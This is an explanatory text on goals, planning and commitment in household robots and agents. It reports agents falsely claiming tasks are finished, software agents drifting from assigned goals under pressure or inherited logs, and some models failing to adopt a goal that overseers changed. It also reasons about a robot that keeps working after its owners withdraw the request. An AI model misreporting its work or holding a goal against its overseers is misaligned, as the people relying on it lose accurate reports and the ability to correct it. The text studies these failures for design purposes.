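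Checklist items may conflict. If one requires clear counters and another requires tomorrow's lunchbox to be out on the counter, the robot can put the lunchbox away and take it out again all night. Other conflicts depend on the robot's resources. Suppose the battery is at 60% and must stay above 20%, and that loading the dishwasher takes 20 percentage points, the counters 15 and the hob 10. The robot can do any two of these jobs, but all three would leave it at 15%. Harland and colleagues argue that an agent that can foresee this should suspend or abort an achievement goal instead of knowingly violating a maintenance goal. They also point out that the agent may be able to find a subset of the jobs that it can do safely.

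A condition with a single threshold can make a robot switch back and forth. If the robot docks whenever its charge is below 20% and leaves whenever it is above, it will leave at 20.1% and turn back almost immediately. The usual remedy is two thresholds, such as docking at 20% and leaving at 80%. The event monitor in the previous section similarly used different levels for the start and end of an interaction, and a thermostat can switch on at 19°C and off at 20°C. A wider gap reduces switching but lets the room drift further from the temperature the owners want.

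A robot may also keep repeating a repair that can't succeed. Harland and colleagues assume that recovery goals usually succeed, so their agent retries one that fails. If the residue on the hob is really a scratch, the robot will scrub it at every check unless the failure condition limits the number of attempts. Software agents have a milder version of this problem. When OpenClaw converted heartbeats into ordinary jobs, it dropped their special suppression of duplicates, so a user may now get the same update repeatedly.

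Silence is also ambiguous, since it could mean that every item passed, that the check never ran, or that the check itself failed. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes condition watchers, small scripts that wake the model only if something has changed. It warns that a watcher that goes quiet when its check fails or times out "looks healthy while ...". A kitchen robot could avoid this by recording the time and result of each inspection, including those that led to no work.

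### Work marked done that is not

All of this requires the robot to tell whether an item passes. The first section described a grasping skill that reported success while the cup was still on the shelf. A robot that ticks off "no dishes in the sink" when the loading skill finishes will regularly make this kind of mistake, so the verification step needs a new observation of the sink.

Current models do not judge that evidence very reliably. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that automatic success detectors are biased towards reporting success and that robot agents often declare a task finished too early. In one simulated test of tasks that rely on memory, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes, and its most common failure was claiming success prematurely.

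An experiment on RoboDojo, a set of robot manipulation tasks, measured this more directly. At first, responses from the robot's tools showed when it had succeeded. The researchers then hid this information, so the agents had to decide for themselves when an episode was over. Across 50 episodes on 10 tasks, one system's average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and another's fell from 42.0 to 26.1. The sample is small, but the drops are large, and a home is more like the second condition because no program there tells the robot that the sink is empty. In a separate navigation test, removing the component that verified outcomes nearly eliminated success, even with the same model.

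Sometimes the correct answer is that the robot can't tell, such as when a kettle hides part of the counter. On a benchmark of questions about physical scenes, the best frontier model recognized 42.79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 91.17% for people. A robot with this weakness might approve the counter when it should move and look again. None of these results comes from a robot looking after a home for weeks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found no benchmark that tests a role sustained over days.

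The robot may also get no answer, for example when it sends the dishwasher a start command and the connection times out. The machine may or may not have started, and if the same command also pauses it, resending it could stop a running cycle. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends treating the outcome as unknown, then querying the device and observing the scene again before any retry.

Repeated checks catch some false passes, since a plate that the robot overlooked at 20:00 may be obvious at 20:30. But the formula for the average delay holds only if mistakes are independent, and a robot that looks from the same spot with the same camera and model will often repeat its mistakes. It could miss a cup behind the kettle for days. Looking from another angle would help more than looking again from the same spot. For the dishwasher, a power meter on the socket would provide evidence that doesn't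 depend on the robot's camera.

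## Planning, or how a robot works out the steps

A failed checklist item shows what is wrong with the kitchen, but not which actions would fix it. If there are dirty plates in the sink and the dishwasher is full of clean ones, the robot has to work out that it must unload the dishwasher before it can load the dirty plates. Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences before taking them. The simplest formal version is classical planning.

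### Unload, load, run

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, define a planning domain as

$$\Sigma = (S, A, \gamma),$$

where *S* is a finite set of states, *A* is a finite set of actions, and γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. If the action is impossible in that state, γ has no value there. A planning problem adds an initial state *s*₀ and a set of goal states *S*<sub>g</sub>. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if carrying them out in order from *s*₀ ends in a goal state.

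In a tiny domain, a programmer can store every value of γ in a table. But a kitchen with 20 objects, each in one of five places, has about 95 trillion arrangements. For larger domains, the *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* recommend describing how each action changes the properties of a state, then generating states from the initial one as needed during the search. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards.

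Two variables are enough for the dishwasher problem. *Pile* is where the dirty plates are waiting (sink, counter or none), and *machine* is what the dishwasher contains (clean dishes, dirty dishes or nothing).

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| unload | machine = clean | machine becomes empty |
| load | pile ≠ none; machine = empty | pile becomes none; machine becomes dirty |
| run | machine = dirty | machine becomes clean |
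| stack | pile = sink | pile becomes counter |

The evening starts with pile = sink and machine = clean. The goal is pile = none and machine = clean. A breadth-first search examines all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on:

1. From the start, the robot could unload, which leads to (sink, empty), or stack the plates on the counter, which leads to (counter, clean). It can't load a full machine or run one with no dirty dishes in it. Neither new state is the goal.
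2. From (sink, empty), loading leads to (none, dirty) and stacking leads to (counter, empty). From (counter, clean), unloading leads to (counter, empty) again, so the search discards the duplicate.
3. From (none, dirty), running the machine leads to (none, clean), which is the goal.

The search returns "unload, load, run", because

$$\gamma(\gamma(\gamma(s_0, \text{unload}), \text{load}), \text{run}) \in S_g.$$

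The robot has not moved yet. "Stack, unload, load, run" would also solve the problem, but it is longer.

The first step, unloading, increases the number of failed goal conditions from one to two. A robot that only took actions that reduced this number would never begin. The search can still include this step because it evaluates a sequence of actions by its final state.

All this rests on strong assumptions. According to Nau (2022), in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting*, they are a finite, static world with one actor, no simultaneous actions, no explicit time and no uncertainty. An owner who puts a mug in the freshly emptied dishwasher violates several of these. A wash cycle may take two hours, but in the model the action "run" is instantaneous. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) warned that descriptions of this kind are often too abstract to be much use to a system that has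 to act. For example, the action "load" doesn't specify how to hold a wet plate.

### A stored recipe in the same kitchen

A robot can also carry out a plan that somebody else worked out earlier. The textbook by Ghallab and colleagues gives a short procedure for this, which checks one action at a time without predicting anything. The robot observes the current state, takes the next action in the plan, and performs it if its preconditions hold. If they don't hold, the procedure stops and reports failure.

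Here is how two such recipes do in four versions of the kitchen, compared with a fresh search:

| Kitchen at 20:00 | Search | Recipe "load, run" | Recipe "unload, load, run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| plates in sink, machine full of clean dishes | unload, load, run | fails at "load" | works |
| plates in sink, machine empty | load, run | works | fails at "unload" |
| no plates waiting, machine full of dirty dishes | run | fails at "load" | fails at "unload" |
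| no plates waiting, machine full of clean dishes | no action | fails at "load" | empties the machine, then fails at "load" |

In the last row, the kitchen already meets the goal, and the longer recipe changes it so that it no longer does. The owners may still be glad that the machine is empty, which suggests that the goal needs work too. A recipe without the precondition check would do worse. In the first kitchen, "load, run" would put dirty plates in among the clean ones and wash everything.

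A programmer can repair a recipe by adding branches, such as "if the machine holds clean dishes, unload it first". This model has only nine states, so someone could write the right response for each. The branching recipe would then produce the same actions as the search in every state without looking ahead, because the programmer would have done the planning in advance.

To let a planning robot wash by hand, a programmer adds one action description, which the search can then use in any plan. With a recipe, the programmer has to go back through every branch to add the same ability. But a recipe needs almost no computation, and an owner can read in advance what it will do. In *AI Classical and Non-deterministic Planning*, Sardiña compares a hand-programmed routine for patrolling and fighting monsters with a pair of action descriptions for the same job, and concludes that neither approach is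 strictly better.

### Other uses of the word

Roboticists use "planning" for several computations besides this kind of search.

Before acting, the belief-desire-intention programs described earlier only check which of their ready-made plans fit the current goal and context. In their basic form, they don't need to predict what a plan will lead to, so this isn't planning in the sense used here. Some systems also search ahead through combinations of stored methods before choosing one, which does count as planning.

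Motion planning works on geometry. Gammelli and colleagues describe it as translating higher-level decisions into motions the robot can physically carry out, and they place it in the "act" part of their see-think-act cycle, separate from the "think" part where a robot decides what to do. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulator for household robots, a path planner finds a route wide enough for the robot's body and finds another if a person or a moved object blocks the way. A second program works out where the robot can stand to reach an object and which joint angles its arm needs. Both programs compute consequences before the robot moves, but only for the robot's body. A motion planner doesn't represent whether dishes are clean, so it can find a collision-free path for a dirty plate into a dishwasher full of clean ones if there is a gap.

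A language model may write a numbered list of steps, carry out the first and revise the rest when something goes wrong. Before acting, it generates text one token at a time. The text may include predictions ("the machine is full, so loading will fail"), or the model may reproduce a sequence that is common in its training data. The list looks the same either way, so a written plan is weak evidence of planning.

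One robot can combine different ways of working out its movements. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), GPT-6 Astra uses camera images to choose a position and orientation for the robot's hand and how far to open the gripper. A separate motion planner, cuRobo, then computes the joint movements. Whether this robot counts as planning its movements depends on which component we mean.

### HomeBody, a humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen

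*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Stanford and Caltech that combines a general model with a set of ready-made skills. The robot is a Unitree G1 humanoid, and GPT-6 Astra makes the high-level decisions. The general model calls the skills directly, without the vision-language-action model that is common in the middle layer.

The robot first receives an instruction to look around the kitchen, and Astra chooses where it should go. As it moves, the robot records video, depth images, laser scans and its own joint positions. Astra uses these records to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the room. Huh and colleagues describe the twin as a way to help the model reason about places the robot can't currently see. An engineer could also use such a copy to rehearse actions before the robot takes them.

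A person then gives the robot a task. In one demonstration, somebody has forgotten their medicine and asks the robot to fetch it and to throw out a carton that has gone bad. The medicine is out of view, so the system searches images stored during exploration to find the right drawer. The robot uses its navigation skill to follow a planned route across the map. Using its drawer skill, it lines up its right hand with the handle, hooks the handle and walks backwards to pull the drawer open. It uses another skill to reach in and lift the medicine clear of the drawer's edge. The robot hands over the medicine and then throws out the carton with its left hand.

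Each skill returns a result. If a grasp misses, the skill can retry by itself using the camera. If an action still fails, Astra can choose a different next step. In the other demonstration, the robot gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away spoiled milk and juice cartons. This takes repeated trips, so the system must track what it has already moved.

The demonstrations show that a general model can run multi-step chores in a real kitchen without training for that kitchen, and that it can act on something it saw earlier. Two filmed tasks are too few to estimate how often it succeeds. The footage also makes the robot look faster than it is, because most of the skill clips run at 1.25 times real speed, and the clip of the robot picking from a drawer runs at 14 times real speed before slowing to 4.

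These two tasks are also a weak test of planning. The coffee bags can go to the island in almost any order, and a drawer obviously has to be open before a hand can reach into it. A model that only chose a sensible next step each time could do both. The dishwasher problem would be a better test because the right first step leaves more of the goal unmet. Even so, a model trained on enough text about dishwashers might get that step right from memory.

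### What it costs to think first

A computer can search nine kitchen states in well under a second. Asking a large general model what to do next takes much longer. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team had Astra produce movement targets for a simulated walking robot. A 30-second walk took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. The experiment was possible only because the simulator paused during each call.

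Walking is one of the worst uses of such a model, but object handling is slow too. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that Astra averaged 7.82 minutes per episode on one set of simulated manipulation tasks, roughly nine times as long as trained policies, and 28.43 minutes on another. Some tasks on real robots took about 20 minutes. According to the paper, the test settings are not directly comparable, but the differences are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

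In a home, the scene keeps changing in the meantime. A person walking at one metre per second crosses a four-metre kitchen in four seconds. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, measured the effect of this in simulated city streets, where eight models steered a robot past pedestrians and vehicles. The models averaged between 4.9 and 40.4 seconds per decision. On the hardest routes, the researchers compared runs in which the world stopped while the model was deciding with runs in which it carried on:

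| | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it with no safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |

About 84% of the collisions in the running world happened while the model was still deciding. Raising the models' reasoning effort above its default made results worse overall, with collisions rising from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. Going from medium to high effort increased Claude Fable 5.1's progress per decision from 1.69 to 1.88 metres, but increased the time per decision from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds.

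These figures overstate the danger in a kitchen because the streets were crowded, one long contact could count as several collisions, and the robot had no fast layer that could move it aside or revise a move while the model was computing. A household robot with an event monitor like the one described earlier would avoid some of these contacts, but a plan based on an old picture may still no longer fit the room.

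One remedy is to get more out of each decision. Across the eight models, response time alone explained 78.4% of the variation in collisions, while response time multiplied by the number of decisions explained 93.4%. With only eight models, this is a rough pattern, and Inkling departs from it. Inkling spent about 17 minutes of each run deciding (38.5 decisions at 26.0 seconds each), compared with about 10 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol (69.1 decisions at 8.4 seconds each). Inkling still had slightly fewer collisions, 21.9 per run against 25.6. It tended to choose longer moves and rarely waited, which may have made up for some of its slowness.

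The alternative is to leave most of the motion to a faster component. The Galbot Team let a trained policy propose movements, which Astra accepted or corrected. On ten two-armed tasks, the combination succeeded in 24 of 50 trials, compared with 13 of 50 for Astra alone, and used a little over half as many tokens. The policy supplied 85.6% of the movement steps. The combination did no better than Astra alone on a set of mostly simple pick-and-place tasks, for which the policy had no specific training. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials alone and 46 of 50 with the policy's help.

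Making a plan once and then following it takes the least computation, but someone has to decide when the robot should abandon the plan. The next section covers that decision.

### Good behaviour without search

The branching recipe for nine kitchen states acts exactly like a planner. A trained neural network could be a much larger version of that recipe. It may have been trained on so many situations that it has a good response to nearly any input, even when the task requires a first step that looks wrong.

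Xu and colleagues wrote a program that chose good moves through the streets with A*, a standard search algorithm, and exact information about the route and the speed of pedestrians. They then trained a small vision-language model to imitate the program's choices from camera images and text. The trained model reached its destination in 87.5% of runs on maps it had not seen, compared with 25.0% for the same model without the training. The search program planned its moves, but the success rate does not show whether the trained model also plans or has learned which move usually goes with which view.

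Success on unfamiliar problems is weak evidence that a robot is planning. A stored response is less likely to fit such problems, but a network can also learn rules of thumb that work well beyond its training examples. Blocking the robot's usual method and watching what it does can give stronger evidence, and a researcher with access to the network can also examine its internal workings.

### Looking for plans inside a network

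The most thorough evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a γ function or a search procedure. Other researchers had already found that the network played better with extra time to compute. That suggests planning, but complicated rules of thumb could also explain it.

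Bush and colleagues set three conditions. The network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

For the first, they trained simple decoders to read the network's internal activity at each square and predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. (Researchers call these decoders linear probes, an unrelated use of the word "probe".) The decoders did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network was representing its own future moves. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

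The evidence for evaluation is less rigorous. It consists mainly of examples in which a decoded route runs into an obstacle and the network replaces it with a longer route that works. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before playing, its decoded plans became more accurate during the wait.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built 200 puzzles with a short and a long way to reach the boxes, and changed the network's internal activity so that it represented the long way. The network then took the long way and solved the puzzle in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer changed. Random changes of similar size worked in about 30%. In puzzles where the change concerned a box's route, the success rates were lower, at 56.2% to 80.6%, against 4.1% to 31.5% for random changes. These results are much stronger evidence than decoding alone, because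 they show that the network uses the information.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found 59 channels that hold planned moves in particular directions. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid over the board. Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of what γ does in the kitchen example. These weights extend a route forward from a box and backward from a target. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps so that another route can replace it.

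When the researchers erased what those 59 channels had stored from earlier moves, the rate of solved puzzles fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of planning channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the rate by 41.3%. The main findings held in four other networks that the researchers had trained separately. Strengthening the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 also let the original network solve a 40 by 40 puzzle, though it had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares.

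So a network can learn to plan without anyone building a planner into it. How far this extends to household robots is unclear, because Sokoban has a small, fully visible board and fixed rules, and the network's internal grid matches the game's squares. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

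The same work is harder in language models, where plans aren't laid out on a board. A powerful decoder might also work out the plan by itself rather than reading it from the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) guards against this by having its decoder predict all steps of a route at once, so that it can't derive later steps from its predictions of earlier ones.

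A researcher may be able to decode upcoming text from a model's internal activity even when that activity does not help produce the text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates the two cases by copying internal activity from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. The researchers looked in particular at the line break, a natural place for a model to prepare the next line. Only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B, had activity there that affected what it wrote afterwards.

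## How long a robot keeps a goal and what makes it drop one

A plan can fail while the goal behind it is still worth pursuing. If the dishwasher won't start, the robot has to give up on running it, but the owners still need clean plates. The robot therefore needs one rule for how long to keep a plan and another for how long to keep a goal. Agent theorists took their rules from a philosophical account of intention.

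In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are more than strong desires. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) summarizes his view that intentions are partial plans a person is committed to carrying out. An intention limits what the person still has to deliberate about. For example, someone may want both to cook tonight and to eat out, but once they intend to cook, they stop comparing restaurants and start thinking about what to buy.

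*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) lists several requirements for intentions that come from Bratman. An intention normally gives the agent a problem to solve and rules out other intentions that conflict with it. The agent also tracks whether its attempts succeed. A robot that intends to empty the sink by 21:00 would work out how to make room in the dishwasher, refuse another job that needs the same hour, and try again if a plate slid back into the sink.

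### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned this idea into logic by specifying the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. In the notation of Creel and colleagues, agent *x* has a persistent goal φ when

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(x,\varphi) \equiv\; & \text{CHOOSE}(x,\text{LATER}\,\varphi) \,\wedge\, \text{BEL}(x,\neg\varphi) \\
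& \wedge\, \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,\varphi) \vee \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg\varphi),\; \neg\text{CHOOSE}(x,\text{LATER}\,\varphi)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

BEL stands for what the agent believes and CHOOSE for what it has chosen as a goal. LATER φ means φ is false now but will be true later, and □¬φ means φ will never be true. BEFORE(*a*, *b*) means that if *b* ever comes true, *a* comes true first. If φ is "the sink is empty", the robot has chosen an empty sink as its goal and believes the sink is not empty yet. It will not give up the goal until it believes either that the sink is empty or that it never will be.

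Cohen and Levesque let a goal depend on a reason *q*, so the agent may also drop the goal if it believes *q* is false, written BEL(*x*, ¬*q*). If *q* is "the owners want the sink empty", the robot keeps the goal until it believes that the goal is achieved, that it is impossible, or that the owners no longer want the sink empty.

Here is how these conditions work out in the kitchen:

- The robot finishes loading, looks at the sink and sees nothing in it. It drops the goal. It would do the same if it overlooked a cup, because the definition refers to what the robot believes.
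- An owner loads the plates while the robot is wiping the hob. The goal is about the sink and not about who empties it, so the robot can drop it, but only after looking again.
- The drain is blocked and the sink is full of dirty water. This does not justify dropping the goal, because a plumber could fix the drain on Thursday, and "never" is a strong condition. If the goal were "the sink is empty by 21:00 tonight", the robot could give it up.
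- The owners decide to leave the dishes to soak overnight. Under the basic definition, the robot has to keep the goal. Under the version with a reason, it can stop.

The wording of the goal matters in the second case. Cohen and Levesque define an intention to bring something about as a persistent goal of having done it oneself. If an owner helps by loading the plates, a robot with that goal might, in principle, put them back in the sink and load them again.

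In this logic, a robot that loses its reason for a goal may drop the goal but doesn't have to. It has to drop the goal if it believes the sink is already empty or never will be, because agents can choose only futures that they believe possible. A robot could therefore understand that its owners had withdrawn the request, keep loading, and still satisfy the definition. Owners would presumably want a stricter rule, under which withdrawing a request always ends the goal.

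Some programming languages enforce part of this automatically. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduces one called GOAL. A GOAL agent has one database of beliefs and another of goals, and it can't have a goal that its beliefs already imply. As soon as it records that the sink is empty, it loses the goal of having an empty sink. The program can also adopt or drop goals explicitly. Automatic removal suits achievement goals but not standing goals, which have to remain after they are satisfied.

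The original theory also has two odd consequences, which Creel and colleagues take from the computer scientist Munindar Singh. First, Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever. If a robot has the goal of emptying the sink, is never wrong in believing the sink empty, and never comes to think the goal impossible, then the sink will be emptied even if the robot stays on its dock. Second, a robot cannot intentionally wipe the hob twice in a row, because after the first wipe it has already done what it would intend to do. To avoid the first problem, Creel and colleagues assume that agents do not put off acting forever. For the second, they tie each action to an expected outcome, so that the robot can intend the second wipe to remove what the first one left.

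### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff treat intentions as separate from beliefs and goals, which lets them describe agents that hold on to their intentions more or less tightly:

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | Drain blocked for good | Owners call it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | keeps trying | keeps trying |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success possible | stops | keeps trying |
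| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | stops once it gives up the goal | stops once it gives up the goal |

Single-minded commitment is close to Cohen and Levesque's basic definition, but as written it is slightly less strict. A robot that becomes unsure whether the drain can be cleared may give up, because it no longer believes that success is possible. Under the basic definition, it would have to be convinced that success is impossible before giving up.

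Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. They too assume that no intention lasts forever, and such an agent can stop only when it believes it has succeeded. The proof guarantees actual success only if the agent's beliefs are true. If a robot faces a permanently blocked drain, the theorem could hold only if the robot mistakenly believed it had succeeded. Robots do make such mistakes, as the premature claims of success described earlier show.

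An agent can also combine strategies. Rao and Georgeff describe one that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. In the kitchen, the robot's owners could cancel the clearing at any time, but once it had decided to use the dishwasher, it would not keep reconsidering whether to ask somebody to wash up by hand.

### How often to reconsider

Even an open-minded robot has to check whether anything has changed, which takes time. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated robot and a changing, unpredictable world for it, and researchers could adjust both. They expected the best way of reasoning about plans to depend on the robot's world.

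Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified Tileworld, a grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and compared each agent's score with the points available. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because bold agents kept heading for holes that had disappeared and missed new ones nearby.

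A rough calculation shows how this trade-off might look in a kitchen. Suppose that checking whether the current job still makes sense takes *c* seconds, during which the robot does no work, and that events which make the job pointless occur at an average rate of λ per second. If the robot checks every *T* seconds, it spends about *c*/*T* of its time checking. Each event also wastes *T*/2 seconds of work on average before the robot notices. The share of time lost is therefore about

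$$L(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}.$$

If a slow foundation model takes 20 seconds per check and one such event happens every hour, the robot should check about every six minutes. If an event happens every ten minutes, it should check about every two and a half minutes. With a detector that takes only 0.2 seconds, the robot should check every 38 seconds even in a kitchen with one event an hour. This is one reason to run a fast event monitor alongside the slow model.

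The calculation treats all wasted work as equally bad. A robot that keeps loading plates its owner wanted left to soak wastes a few minutes, but one that keeps carrying a hot pan towards a counter where a child has just sat down could injure someone. Stopping can also take extra work that it doesn't take in the grid world, because a robot holding a pan has to put it down safely before it can do anything else.

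### Goals, memories and processes that persist

An AI system can remember last week or be always on without having a persistent goal, although people call it persistent in both cases. The timetable robot's scheduler could run for years even though nothing in its program would look for another way to clean the kitchen when a step fails. A robot could also remember after a restart that the hob was dirty last night and have no goal of cleaning it. Conversely, OpenClaw's checklist stayed in force between heartbeat checks without the model having to run.

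When an owner switches a robot off, its process ends, but a goal in its storage may take effect again when it restarts. Ferreira distinguishes shutting an agent down from revoking its mandate, which ends its authority to act for somebody. Different parties may hold these two powers, as when a company operates an agent on a customer's behalf. An owner who no longer wants the kitchen cleared should revoke the mandate for that job, and can leave the robot on for others.

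In current robots, continuous operation is clearest in the lower layers. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a design in which the body controller runs all the time and control skills run for the duration of a subtask. The foundation model runs only when a decision is needed, such as after a skill fails or a new request arrives.

HomeBody's search for the medicine showed memory that outlasts a single instruction, which is a weaker requirement than surviving a restart. Longer memory needs storage outside the model, because a context of 128,000 tokens holds only about three minutes of dense sensor records from a robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* mentions a system called Thea that keeps a persistent record of objects and their relations. The paper also recommends storing when and how the robot learned each fact, because somebody may have moved the object since then.

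Robots such as HomeBody have kept a goal despite obstacles within a task, by retrying or choosing a different step, but there is no comparable evidence that they do so over days or weeks.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

An agent may also move away from its goal without good reason. Researchers call this goal drift and have measured it mainly in software agents, so the results below are only indirect evidence about robots.

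In the most recent measurements, agents drifted very little from their task. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from written specifications. The builds took hours and around a thousand model calls, and the software condensed each agent's context several times. They sampled operations from each quarter of a run and had a language model judge whether each one still served the task. Over full runs, the share that served the task was 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3's share was lowest in the first quarter, at 84.5%, and was 96.2% in the last, whereas gradual forgetting would have lowered it over the run.

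The agents changed their plans more than their goals. In the last quarter of the largest tasks, 91.4% of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations followed its original plan, and all of them served the task. Most of the operations outside the plan were additions approved after it had written the plan. Staying on task did not guarantee a good game, as even the best agent scored 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games worked as specified.

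Those agents had no rival goal pulling them away. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, supplied one. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio with a goal such as minimizing carbon emissions. News articles and emails then argued for profit instead, without ever instructing the agent to switch. The drift score compares the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks in an ordinary run, *s*<sub>b</sub>, with the share under pressure, *s*<sub>e</sub>:

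$$GD = \max(0,\; s_b - s_e).$$

An agent that puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in an ordinary run and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the assigned goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent to pursue only that goal reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

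Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found practically no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments. In one variant, models spent new money on the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Similarly, a new model in a household robot could neglect to wipe the hob after reading the log of an older model that had gradually stopped doing so.

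Menon and colleagues also found that some models kept a goal too long. After 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting usually adopted it. A kitchen robot with this fault would keep emptying the sink after its owners had given it a different task. All these models are at least a year old, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is today.

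Storing commitments outside the language model may help keep an agent from dropping them. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built a game-playing agent in which ordinary code stored the current plan. The measured rate of plan abandonment was 0.00 with the store and 1.00 without it. But the test covered only one game, with three runs per condition. One of the runs without the store produced no score, and the agent never completed a level. Without the store, the software also worked out what the plan would have been but did not show it to the agent, so the agent may have been counted as abandoning the plan when it was following another one for the same goal.

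Observers often can't tell whether a robot's change of course is drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no agreed criterion for separating drift from acceptable adaptation. Cohen and Levesque's conditions offer a partial one, if the robot logs the belief that led it to drop a goal. An engineer could then count a dropped goal as drift when the log shows no belief that meets the conditions, and check the other beliefs against what happened in the kitchen. Unless someone also asked the owners, this test would miss a robot that misunderstood them and logged a belief that they no longer wanted the sink emptied.

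## Objectives learned from experience

A robot can learn a great deal without any change in its objective. After three months in a home, the kitchen robot might clear faster, start at a different hour and leave the frying pan in the sink. An engineer looking for goal drift could find all three changes suspicious, but leaving the pan may be the only one that involves a change in the robot's objective.

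### Four things that experience can change

| What changes | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Skill | the robot drops fewer glasses |
| Belief about the home | the colander is now in the left-hand cupboard |
| Rule for when to help | start when the owners leave the table, not at 20:00 |
| Estimate of what the household wants | a pan left to soak now scores higher than a scrubbed one |

In the simplest case, a robot with a learned objective takes the action with the highest expected score:

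$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_s \Pr(s \mid h_t) \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, \hat U(s').$$

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is the robot's history, *s* is a possible state of the kitchen now, *s*′ is a possible state afterwards, and *Û* is the robot's estimate of how much the household would like that result. The first probability represents the robot's beliefs about the home. The second depends on its skill, because a robot with a better grip is more likely to get the glass onto the shelf. A rule for when to help either determines when the robot does this calculation or replaces it with a ready-made response, and is not part of the formula.

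Only a change in *Û* revises the objective. To test for one, an engineer could have the robot's software score two finished kitchens before and after the robot gains experience, one with the mugs on a rack by the kettle and one with them in the cupboard. If the ranking reverses, the objective has probably changed. However, the ranking could also reverse because the robot has learned about later consequences, such as mugs going mouldy in a damp cupboard. In that case, its objective would still be clean mugs.

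A note in a robot's memory may not show whether the robot has learned a fact or a new objective. "Mugs go in the cupboard" could describe where the mugs usually are or where the owners like them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a design in which the foundation model receives a known preference about where a cup belongs along with current observations and the task history. An engineer would therefore have to see how the robot uses the note. More memory can also help a robot finish a longer job without changing its objective. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence, a US start-up that makes general-purpose robot models, added long- and short-term memory that let its robots do complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

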